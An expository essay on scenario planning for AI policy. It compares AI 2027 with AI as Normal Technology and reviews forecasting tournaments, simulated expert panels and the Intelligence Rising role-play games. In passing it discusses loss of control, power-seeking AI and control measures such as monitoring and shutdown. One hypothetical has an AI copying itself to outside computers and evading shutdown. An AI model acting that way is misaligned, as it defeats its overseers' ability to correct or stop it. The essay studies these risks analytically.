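Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing methods, building products and people using them, and argue that each step has its own speed limit. For example, Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because it had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but this came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. On this view, how fast the methods improve doesn't matter much, because their effects depend on how fast people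 adopt them.

*AI 2027* accepts much of this for today's systems. But its scenario does not depend on hospitals or factories adopting AI quickly, because the user that matters is the AI company itself. That company, OpenBrain, has no cautious customers to persuade or buildings to redesign. Evidence about sepsis tools therefore helps predict when a hospital will change, but is much less useful for predicting when a research laboratory will. Faster research in a laboratory also does not by itself change a hospital.

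**Control.** Both teams describe the same chain of causes, in which growing capability gives AI systems power and that power leads to a loss of control, but they want to break it in different places. The *AI 2027* team doubts that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so it thinks the systems' aims have to be right. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment will work as a main defence. They want to keep the systems from gaining power with measures borrowed from engineering and computer security, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutdown, reversible actions, and access only to what a task requires. They think this is manageable because they don't expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. If they are wrong, the safeguards will have to hold against systems much smarter than the safeguards' designers.

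**Policy.** Each team's recommendation follows from its other beliefs. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the *AI 2027* team now calls for a deal between all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that the last stretch of development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, oppose strategies that depend on stopping dangerous systems from spreading. They argue that nuclear treaties could rely on enriched uranium being hard to get, whereas AI techniques are well known and openly released models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather spend on resilience, such as finding security holes in schools, hospitals and power grids, or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that slow adoption gives no protection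 against criminals, who can do harm with AI without first reorganising a company.

The two policies conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, while the other team thinks ordinary safeguards would fail as systems become superhuman. A ministry could test how each policy would perform if the opposing team were right, which is more useful than asking which team is more convincing.

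A comparison of scenarios should also check whether one depends on something the other leaves out. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, because it is partly classified and works differently. They treat races between companies as an old problem that regulators have solved before, in meat-packing, steamboats and aviation. In *AI 2027*, rivalry between two states leaves nobody time to be careful. The two accounts therefore differ in whether they include this rivalry, as well as in how they expect a race to go.

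People who share most of the *AI 2027* team's beliefs can still disagree about one of them. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the team's emphasis on self-improvement but calls only the "Race" ending realistic. It says the "Slowdown" ending, in which people regain control, depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". Shell's planners had also used the word "miracle" for their managers' favourite future.

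### What both teams accept

In July 2025 some of these people spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise they failed. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen reworked it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The text has 11 points of agreement. By "strong AGI" it means systems that can do virtually everything people can do at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. The main points are:

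- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. If developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be normal at all.
- By 2027 or 2028, AI systems may match or beat experts on most of the tests that developers now use. Even at the end of 2029, they may still fail at simple jobs such as booking a flight on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and early that year the world will probably look much as it did in 2025.
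- Nobody has solved alignment. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current systems away from autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should check their systems, and governments need enough expertise to follow what is going on.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

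Some of this agreement is weak. Given how the text defines strong AGI, nobody could call its sudden arrival normal. The *AI 2027* team agrees "only barely" on the date, because Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030 by then. The two teams share an expectation about tests but have long disagreed about what the scores show. Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores are poor evidence of whether AI can do a job, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thinks some tests of research skill are important evidence of how close automation is.

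The agreement on policy is more substantial. Two groups with opposite pictures of 2035 both want audits, disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and officials who understand the technology, so a ministry could reasonably adopt these measures whichever scenario it finds more convincing. For a plan that ends in 2028, the ministry could also treat much of the common ground as fixed and spend its effort elsewhere, while keeping one scenario in which things move faster, because five or six well-informed people can still share a mistake. For planning beyond 2030, the ministry needs both accounts.

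In a guide to their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a "middle ground" between the two accounts is hard to find. One heading in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter reads "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another". This is also a problem for anyone trying to write a compromise scenario by moving every date to somewhere in between. Delaying the start of a self-improvement loop to 2040 would not remove the loop, and the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor propose would still need to work against it.

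### How one institution chose its drivers

Governments usually want a range of futures, but these two teams each offered only one. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set of scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025 and described its method in unusual detail. It avoided the two-axis grid because it wanted to vary more than two factors.

Its team began with 25 possible drivers that could change major decisions about AI. It kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible:

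- AI agents that can do common office tasks reliably
- AI that speeds up AI research at least threefold
- safeguards good enough to prevent large-scale misuse
- a method of alignment that works even when people can no longer judge the systems' work
- a US lead over China of less than a year
- one developer at least a year ahead of all the others
- powerful models that anyone can download
- an escalating race between the US and Chinese governments
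- a binding international agreement to restrict advanced AI

The team called many of the drivers it discarded "upstream" or "downstream", meaning causes or effects of the drivers it kept. It classed public backlash as upstream because backlash would have its effect mainly through an international agreement or a halt to development. It classed job losses as downstream because they would depend on what AI can do. This reasoning is coherent, but it reflects a view of what matters. A trade union would probably have made job losses a driver and asked whether governments, employers or workers decide how many jobs are lost. The team also ranked public backlash as less important than one developer having a year's lead.

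Nine yes-or-no drivers give 512 combinations. The team examined pairs and triplets, threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It explained several of the cuts:

- **An arms race without automated AI research.** The team called this unrealistic, since AI would probably not become a top security priority without rapid gains from research. Someone who thinks governments race for ordinary industrial or military advantage would have kept it.
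- **No automated research and no solution to alignment.** The team considered alignment less critical here, because systems would be less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor's world of unreliable systems in ordinary use falls roughly in this area.
- **Powerful open models without large-scale misuse.** The team did not think this unlikely. It preferred to cover misuse, as the more relevant case for policy. This is the future that Meta described to the White House.
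- **A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no international agreement.** The team assumed that these could not both hold. But if a Chinese developer were more than a year ahead of everyone, the leading American company would not be a year ahead of China, so on a literal reading both would be true. The cut seems to take for granted that any front-runner is American.

These cuts are defensible, since the team had to get from 512 to about ten. It also acknowledged that judgements of plausibility vary from person to person. Publishing the list is useful because it lets readers restore a future the team removed.

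The planners initially assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. After comments from outside experts, they added a second version in which rival blocs settle into a long stand-off. They chose not to assign probabilities to any of the scenarios.

The 20 experts came from universities, civil society and government. The Centre left out people with direct ties to industry to avoid commercial influence. But the experts it names include Kokotajlo and Lifland, and not Narayanan or Kapoor. The planners also used projections from *AI 2027* as a benchmark for how much computing power developers could use. Even "the Plateau", the gloomiest cluster for AI companies, starts with the computing power of the largest training run growing 2.5-fold a year, though that growth then fades quickly. If a ministry finds similar themes in *AI 2027* and the Centre's scenarios, those themes do not come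 from two independent sources.

### Software and simulated experts

People in a workshop can discuss only a few drivers and write only a few stories, so some researchers use computers for part of the work. None of the following examples is about AI policy, but a ministry could use the same tools for it.

Abdelwahed and colleagues treat scenario writing as a search. An analyst describes the actors, what each wants, and which events can follow which. Their program, Polyscene, then finds every outcome that a chain of events can reach within a set length. Unlike an earlier IBM system, it doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood, which would favour what the analysts already expect.

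In one test, the researchers gave the program six countries as of 1 January 2021, with a limit of five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so in principle there are 32,768 combinations of wars. The program returned eight combinations, which involved five pairs in total. By January 2026 three pairs had gone to war (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States), and all three were among the five. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2 per cent of the time. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because a regular newspaper reader in 2021 might well have named the same three. The researchers also built the model after the events, though they took the list of possible actions from an existing classification.

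The scenarios the program missed show more clearly that it reflects the researchers' beliefs. In a test on shipping routes, they had not included moving containers across Panama by rail, so the program could not produce the switch that Maersk made in 2024. It also missed the factory stoppages that followed the attacks on Red Sea shipping, because a stoppage needed more than five events. The program searches thoroughly, but only among the possibilities the researchers thought of. They write that the model records the analyst's every choice, and "the set inherits those choices".

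Ross and Ross go further and replace the analysts with a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The model first played five experts on Germany's energy transition, who chose 15 drivers and filled in the cross-impact scores. It then played ten stakeholders, including "industry", "civil society" and "labour and unions", who picked one pathway to 2050 from a shortlist. The researchers told the simulated experts to be critical and not to agree too quickly. They kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words, a record few human workshops leave, so anyone can trace a decision.

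To widen the range of scenarios, they ran the calculation 10,000 times with random changes to the scores, making larger changes where the simulated experts had been less sure. In the invented example above, this could turn one group's scenario into the other's. If the panel gave its lowest confidence to the +1 for fast growth and control, the score would turn negative in roughly a quarter of the runs, producing the future in which people lose control. If the panel gave its highest confidence, that future would almost never appear. The range of scenarios therefore depends on how accurately the model rates its own confidence.

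The simulated experts also had to agree on one answer to every item, which loses minority views just as averaging does. Gemini plays every expert, so the "trade unionist" gives Gemini's idea of a trade unionist's views. Ross and Ross suggest using different AI models for different experts, which would help a little. They don't compare the results with those of real experts, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

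The instructions to the stakeholder panel also shaped the result. The panel had to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050 unless it could justify an exception, and it chose one that does. It also had to reject pathways with large sudden shifts that lacked a credible explanation. If a ministry applied that rule to AI, it could exclude *AI 2027* before any stakeholder saw it, or keep it, depending on whether the model rated self-improvement as a credible explanation.

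Ross and Ross hope that cheap simulated panels will reduce the dominance of well-funded institutions. A poor country could run one in days, but it would be using a large American company's model to find out what its own fishermen or nurses think. The scoring needs people. If each group from the interviews fills in its own sheet, even for only five or six drivers, the software can add up the scores and show each group which futures its beliefs lead to.

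## Judging which scenarios are plausible

If every group fills in its own sheet, the ministry will have too many scenarios for a minister to read, and someone will shorten the list by asking which ones are plausible. But an official who calls a scenario implausible may mean that it cannot happen, that it probably won't, or that they would hate for it to happen.

### Possible, plausible, probable, preferable

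When the minister's advisers struck out the international cap on computing power as unrealistic, they could have been answering any of these questions:

| Question | What bears on the answer | The cap on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Is it possible? | Logic, the laws of nature, what people are able to do | Yes, since nothing in physics or engineering prevents it |
| Is it plausible? | Whether a believable chain of events leads there from today | Depends on whether each government has a reason to sign and a way to catch cheats |
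| Is it probable? | A number that someone can later check | "There is a 10 per cent chance of a cap by 2035" |
| Is it preferable? | Values | Welcome to someone who fears extinction, unwelcome to someone who wants the fastest possible progress |

The answers often differ. Most of the European Delphi panel wanted strong global institutions or treaties on AI, but few expected them.

Plausibility is the hardest of the four to define. *Understanding "plausibility"* (Urueña, 2019) finds no consensus on what it means in scenario work. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues, 2013) offers a usable test, counting a scenario as sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". This test lets people debate evidence instead of just calling a scenario "unrealistic". In favour of the cap, an official could point to treaties in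 which rivals limited their nuclear weapons. A colleague could reply that inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what a data centre is computing.

People judging a scenario about advanced AI also have to judge two things at once, whether the imagined world will arrive and what would follow if it did. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls this combined judgement "plausibility squared" in *(Im)Plausibility2*. He gives the example of a world where people can read minds. Police there might well arrest people before they commit crimes, but that is no evidence that such a world will arrive. Suppose a panel reads a scenario in which AI systems take over all AI research and governments then lose track of what developers are doing. One member doubts that AI will ever do all the research. Another thinks it will, but expects inspectors to keep up. Both tick "implausible", so the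 team won't learn how they disagree unless it asks about the two steps separately.

Nordmann doubts that any foresight method can settle such claims. He would have planners either treat the future world as purely imaginary and ask whether they want it, or discuss only trends already under way. That is too strict for a ministry, which would end up with something like Shell's six-year plans. But his milder advice, to list every way the assumed world differs from ours, takes a team very little effort.

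### What people go by

People seem to judge a scenario largely by how well it fits what they already think. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which participants in scenario exercises judged plausibility by "what has gone on before". It also cites Schmidt-Scheele's *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020), which combines philosophy, psychology, narrative theory and linguistics with an experiment on what makes scenarios plausible to their users. Schmidt-Scheele argues that what makes a scenario plausible also depends on the method used to build it. A team that compares one group's narrative with another group's table of drivers may therefore be responding to the difference in format as well as to the futures described.

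How plausible an AI scenario seems depends on which precedent comes to mind. Someone who thinks of electricity will find decades of gradual adoption plausible, and someone who thinks of the atomic bomb will find a secret national project plausible.

Derbyshire and colleagues also ran their own experiment on a standard step in scenario workshops, in which participants take a set of linked causes and name the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible. Some participants considered further waves of coronavirus in the UK, and others considered the UK housing market. They gave a low and a high value for outcomes such as the number of deaths. Depending on the condition, the researchers asked for values that were extreme yet still "probable", extreme yet still "plausible", or "surprising". The values in the "probable" and "plausible" conditions did not differ significantly, and a follow-up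 analysis showed that people understood the two words in much the same way. Only the "surprising" condition produced more extreme values.

This is awkward for scenario planners, who use "plausible" because it is supposed to free people from thinking about odds. The result may not carry over fully to AI scenarios, since a number of deaths makes people think about odds more than a story about a treaty does. Still, a facilitator who wants a wide range can easily ask, "What share of office jobs in 2035 would surprise you?"

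The way a team presents a scenario also affects how plausible people find it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated possible answers to questions on a five-point scale from "impossible" to "very likely", with "plausible" in the middle. Some saw an argument for the answer, some saw one against it, and some saw both. The arguments, written by a language model, swayed the ratings. If a ministry's consultants present their favourite scenario with ten slides of reasons and the others with one slide each, the ratings will partly reflect how much support each scenario was given in the presentation.

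Scenarios from familiar publishers also have an advantage. *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo* (Braunreiter et al., 2023) found that executives at Swiss energy utilities often relied on a limited set of scenarios, even though they said they aimed to consider a broad range of futures. Knowing the publisher was an important reason for choosing a scenario.

A team can replace part of this intuition with a checklist. Abdelwahed and colleagues require that each action in a story can be carried out and serves a goal of whoever takes it, that each event connects to the rest, and that the plot does not go in circles. The cap on computing power fails this checklist if the analyst assumes that each government wants only to lead in AI, but passes if the analyst assumes that each also wants to avoid losing control of its own systems. The result still depends on the analyst's beliefs,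 but the advisers can see which one to discuss.

### Why detail misleads

A detailed story is easier to believe than a bare claim, although it is less likely to be true. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people can judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, which they called the conjunction fallacy. This is a mistake because whenever both events happen, the single event happens too.

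Tversky and Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, with 115 participants. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual gave contradictory estimates. But the invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension, and their average estimate was more than three times as high.

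Adding detail does not always make a scenario more convincing. In Derbyshire's experiment, longer chains of causes did not lead people to more extreme values. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a forensic study in which weak evidence of guilt made people less inclined to believe the suspect was guilty. Detail probably misleads people when it supplies a plausible cause. For example, a chip embargo is a plausible cause of a crash programme, but adding that a minor official supported the programme might make the scenario less convincing.

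A scenario becomes less likely with each uncertain step added. Suppose it has eight steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all eight happen is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 per cent. A reader who finds each step likely may wrongly conclude that the whole scenario is likely.

The same calculation can also lead people to dismiss a scenario too readily. If the eight steps were independent, there would be an 80 per cent chance that at least six of them happened, so a scenario can be mostly right even if some of its steps never happen. The 17 per cent is also the chance of only one route to an outcome such as a loss of control over AI, and there may be several.

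Breaking an outcome into steps is still useful for finding out where people differ. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the figures of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk of AI systems that seek power:

| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the steps before |
|---|---|
| Building capable, strategically planning AI systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
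| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power in ways that do great damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% |

Together these probabilities give about 14 per cent. Someone whose estimates are ten percentage points higher at every step gets 25 per cent, and someone whose estimates are ten points lower gets 6 per cent. Small differences of belief can produce a fourfold gap when they all go in the same direction. People seldom put a single step above 90 per cent, so anyone who wants a low total can also get one by adding steps.

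### Are scenarios exempt?

Scenario planners can reply that they never called their stories probable. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008) gives a typical version of this defence, describing the end result as "not an accurate picture of tomorrow, but better decisions about the future".

The defence works for some decisions. If the ministry wants to know whether its ten-year contract with a foreign AI supplier would survive an export ban, the ban only has to be possible. The officials can read the contract, find that it has no exit clause and add one.

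Planning without probabilities stops working when protection is expensive. Building a public data centre in case of a ban might be sensible if the chance were 20 per cent and wasteful if it were 0.1 per cent. If the planners don't give a probability, a minister who has to choose will privately assume one. The planners will also have judged likelihood, at least roughly, since they left out scenarios such as a meteorite hitting the main chip factories. And if readers take "plausible" to mean "probable", as Derbyshire's participants did, a disclaimer at the front of the document won't prevent it.

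*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) argues that planners should stop treating plausibility and probability as an either/or choice. One way to combine them is to assign probabilities to broad outcomes but not to stories. The ministry could ask for the probability of any binding cap on computing power by 2035, and use the treaty story only to think through how it would have to respond. If a team puts dates on its story and calls it a best guess, as in *AI 2027*, it can no longer leave out the story's probability and has to defend it.

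### The 2022 tournament

When a team asks for odds, people with different beliefs give very different numbers for the same future. The best-known evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports answers from 88 superforecasters on AI, so the two totals are probably swapped. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

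Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams, with prizes for good written explanations. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 per cent of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk from AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
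|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction is eight times as high. Differing expectations about when advanced AI will arrive do not explain most of this gap. A survey after the tournament asked people to assume that AGI, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent, which narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold.

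The written arguments suggest that other beliefs were also involved, mostly causal ones about how people and institutions behave. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard because millions of people live in very remote places. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems because handing it control would look risky. Those who were worried argued that people would hand over control because it would be so much more efficient, and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once.

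In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others. He thought the cause might be a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. If so, a ministry that asks only about AI will miss the belief behind the answers. A few questions about pandemics or nuclear war would help to reveal it.

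The two groups disagreed much less about what to do. In surveys before and after the tournament, participants divided an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers and a notional $50 billion among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share of the $50 billion. Many people would call a risk of 0.38 per cent, or about 1 in 260, implausible, but the superforecasters thought it well worth some money. Under Nordmann's rule, by contrast, the possibility that a particle collider creates a black hole and destroys the Earth is simply implausible, however terrible it would be. Whether a tiny chance of a huge loss deserves a scenario is a question about values, and a team should settle it before anyone votes on plausibility.

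The scoring also favoured some beliefs. Nobody can wait until 2100 to check an answer, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. In both groups, the people who did this best tended to give lower risks. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth, the median for catastrophe by 2100 was 3 per cent, against 12 per cent for all 30. This could mean that better judges are less worried, or that the score rewards membership of a group with a shared belief system. The second explanation fits the fact that the superforecasters' advantage came only from predicting one another, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have often discussed forecasts together.

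### The expert panel

For its later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited a larger group of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and asks them new questions every month. Murphy and colleagues note that most of the forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

One early question offered three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that falls short of transforming society. The moderate one lies in between. On average, experts gave 23 per cent to the rapid scenario and 28 per cent to the slow one, which leaves 49 per cent for the moderate one.

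The question behind these figures asked what share of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the answers as probabilities, and the institute agreed to correct its wording after a reader objected. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a more careful version, in which the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. The same answer can reflect very different forecasts. Someone who is certain that 2030 will look moderate, but expects opinion to be divided, could answer 25, 50 and 25. So could someone who sees a one in four chance of a world so transformed that everybody would call it rapid.

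The misreading matters most when someone uses the figures in a further calculation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined much as in the tournament, at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 if progress is slow. If progress is rapid, the risk is roughly five times as high overall and about 12 times as high by 2030, at 1 per cent. Questions like these split Nordmann's squared judgement into its parts, because the panelist takes the world as given and judges only what happens in it. To get a single risk figure, an analyst would also need the probability of each speed of progress. The 23 per cent is the wrong kind of number for this, although it looks like one of those probabilities.

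The latest figures, from spring 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert sees an 80 per cent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition is demanding, since AI has to outperform a top-tenth professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. In 2022 the superforecasters tended to be more sceptical than the experts about fast progress. A ministry that still assumes this may be out of date, although the 2022 questions were different and three years is a small gap between such distant dates.

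### Whose beliefs have fared better

In 2025 the institute scored the tournament questions that had come due. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all subjects, but both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Averaged over four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of about 10 per cent and the experts about 25 per cent.

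The belief that AI would advance quickly has been more accurate, and the more worried group held it more strongly. Even that group underestimated progress, and the newer panel may be doing the same. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A scenario team that relies on expert medians for the speed of AI should therefore include at least one faster case.

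It is harder to say whether the experts' better record on the speed of AI progress makes their 12 per cent estimate of catastrophe more credible than the superforecasters' 2 per cent. A catastrophe requires capable AI, but it also requires people to lose control of it or misuse it, and defences to fail. Test scores are evidence only about capability. Someone could have been badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics contests and still be right that societies are hard to destroy. The institute's review found no clear relation between accuracy on the short-run questions and how much long-run risk people predicted.

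The few AI questions resolved so far are related, so a single mistake, such as underestimating what more computing power would achieve, could have made all four of the superforecasters' answers inaccurate. Their older record comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics, so it gives limited evidence of how well they forecast technology or unprecedented events.

Waiting until the end of 2030 will do little to show which group is right. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.01 per cent, and the experts put it at 0.35 per cent. If none happens, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should raise their trust in the superforecasters only from 50 to 50.1 per cent. Karger warns that researchers don't know how to get reliable answers about very unlikely events, so the gap between the estimates may partly reflect how people handle small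 numbers.

Questions about the links between progress and harm are more promising, because some of them can be answered within a few years. In a pilot, METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI sped up AI research (METR, 2025).

### One number or several

When groups disagree this much, averaging their estimates can produce a figure that neither group accepts. Suppose one group puts the chance of losing control of AI by 2050 at 40 per cent and another puts it at 2 per cent. The average is 21 per cent, which the worried group would consider far too low and the sceptics would consider about ten times too high.

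Someone deciding how much to spend on insurance needs a figure like the average. A minister who has no idea which group is right, and gives each an even chance, should act as though the risk were 21 per cent. But the figure depends on how much she trusts each group, and if officials do the averaging, they decide that for her.

They also choose how to combine the forecasts. Instead of averaging the percentages, some forecasters multiply the odds (two to three for the worried group, one to 49 for the sceptics) and take the square root, which gives about 10 per cent. The tournament used medians, which can change sharply when a few panel members change. If a ministry used the median of a panel with six sceptics and four worried people, its official estimate of the risk would be 2 per cent. Replacing two of the sceptics with worried people would raise the estimate to 40 per cent, while the average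 would rise only from 17 to 25.

A pooled figure is also hard to update. Suppose the worried group gives an 80 per cent chance, and the sceptics 10 per cent, that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and evade attempts to shut it down. If this happens, a minister who had trusted the groups equally should now put eight-ninths of her trust in the worried group. If neither group changes its own estimate, her pooled figure should rise from 21 to about 36 per cent. She can work this out only if someone recorded each group's forecasts separately.

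A scenario exercise should keep the groups' answers separate, and anyone who needs a single number can combine them at the end and state the weights. Each group's entry should give the number of people, the median estimate, the spread and the main reason. The spread matters because a group whose members all say "between 5 and 40 per cent" differs from one in which some say 5 per cent and others say 40, and the ministry would talk to them differently.

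## Acting out scenarios in role-play exercises

The estimates in the ministry's record come from people who answered alone, but many AI scenarios depend on how several parties react to one another. An official can give a cap on computing power a 10 per cent chance without knowing which government would break it first or how the others would respond. In a role-play exercise, participants act as governments, companies or AI systems, and their moves determine the outcome. The military version, the wargame, dates from late eighteenth-century Prussia.

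Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, say role-play is worth using when the outcome depends on the decisions of several parties in conflict, nobody has a clear list of the parties' options, and people expect changes too large to predict by extrapolation. AI policy meets all three conditions. They also cite evidence that role-playing predicts decisions in a conflict better than thinking about them alone, for experts as well as novices. The experimenters could check this because they knew what the real parties had decided, but nobody can yet check a game about superintelligence that way.

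### How a turn works

A game usually starts a few years in the future, with a short description of the world and a role and goals for each player. In the version Avin and colleagues describe, each turn represents one or two years. The players negotiate, choose secret actions and announce public ones, and the facilitator then tells them what has happened in the world. After four to eight turns the group holds a debrief, in which the facilitator reveals anything still hidden and players can dispute the rulings.

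Suppose the ministry plays out the treaty that the minister's advisers struck from the draft. One official plays the US president, another plays China's, and a third plays the head of an American AI company. In the first turn, the presidents agree to the cap. In the second, the company lobbies for an exemption, and the Chinese president secretly builds a data centre larger than the treaty allows. The facilitator has to decide whether inspectors find it.

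The designers' beliefs affect this game through the roles and rules. It has no player for voters or for a European government, so neither can upset the treaty. The players add their own expectations, so the official playing China cheats because he thinks China would. The facilitator decides what each move achieves. If she gives the inspectors a one in three chance of finding the data centre each turn, it stays hidden for three turns about 30 per cent of the time. If she gives them a two in three chance, it stays hidden about 4 per cent of the time. She may never have thought about inspections before, but her guess could decide whether the officials go home believing that treaties work.

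### Intelligence Rising

Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), began with very loose games in which players could choose their own roles and try anything. Over two years the project held more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a population mostly content with its basic income, and reports that someone had built AGI. Three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU, but the facilitator decided how fast the technology advanced and what effects the players' actions had. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes of such games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". They tried to correct for this by keeping up with the research and asking players in the debrief where they disagreed.

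A later, structured version of the game added more rules. Eight players run the US and Chinese governments and two companies, Alphabet and Tencent. Technologies are arranged in a tree, and players must master earlier ones to unlock later ones. Each team has a limited supply of AI "talent" and rolls one die for each unit it assigns to a project. A measure called "world chaos" tracks global instability.

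These rules replace some of the facilitator's beliefs with the designers'. Suppose, for illustration, that a team rolls one die per unit of talent and a project succeeds if any die shows a six. A project with three units of talent then succeeds 42 per cent of the time, and one with six units 67 per cent. Under these rules, more researchers bring faster progress, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. The tree also runs only forwards, so a player who expects AI progress to stall can explore that future only if every team rolls badly or stops trying.

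From September 2020 to July 2024, facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play. They then drew lessons from their own experience by asking three questions, including what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI and which storylines and strategies recurred. Races between states and between developers destabilised the simulated world, and international agreements came under strain. Companies' interests clashed with those of their governments, weak cybersecurity put AI projects at risk, and unexpected crises changed the course of the game. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

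Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presented the project as validating growing alarm that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The games are weak support for that because their designers built in a race, which makes frequent racing unsurprising. Avin and colleagues explain that they made talent scarce partly to create tension between the players, which they think produces more creative ideas. The agreements are more informative because the rules discourage them, though the designers also hoped that role-play would promote shared visions of beneficial AI.

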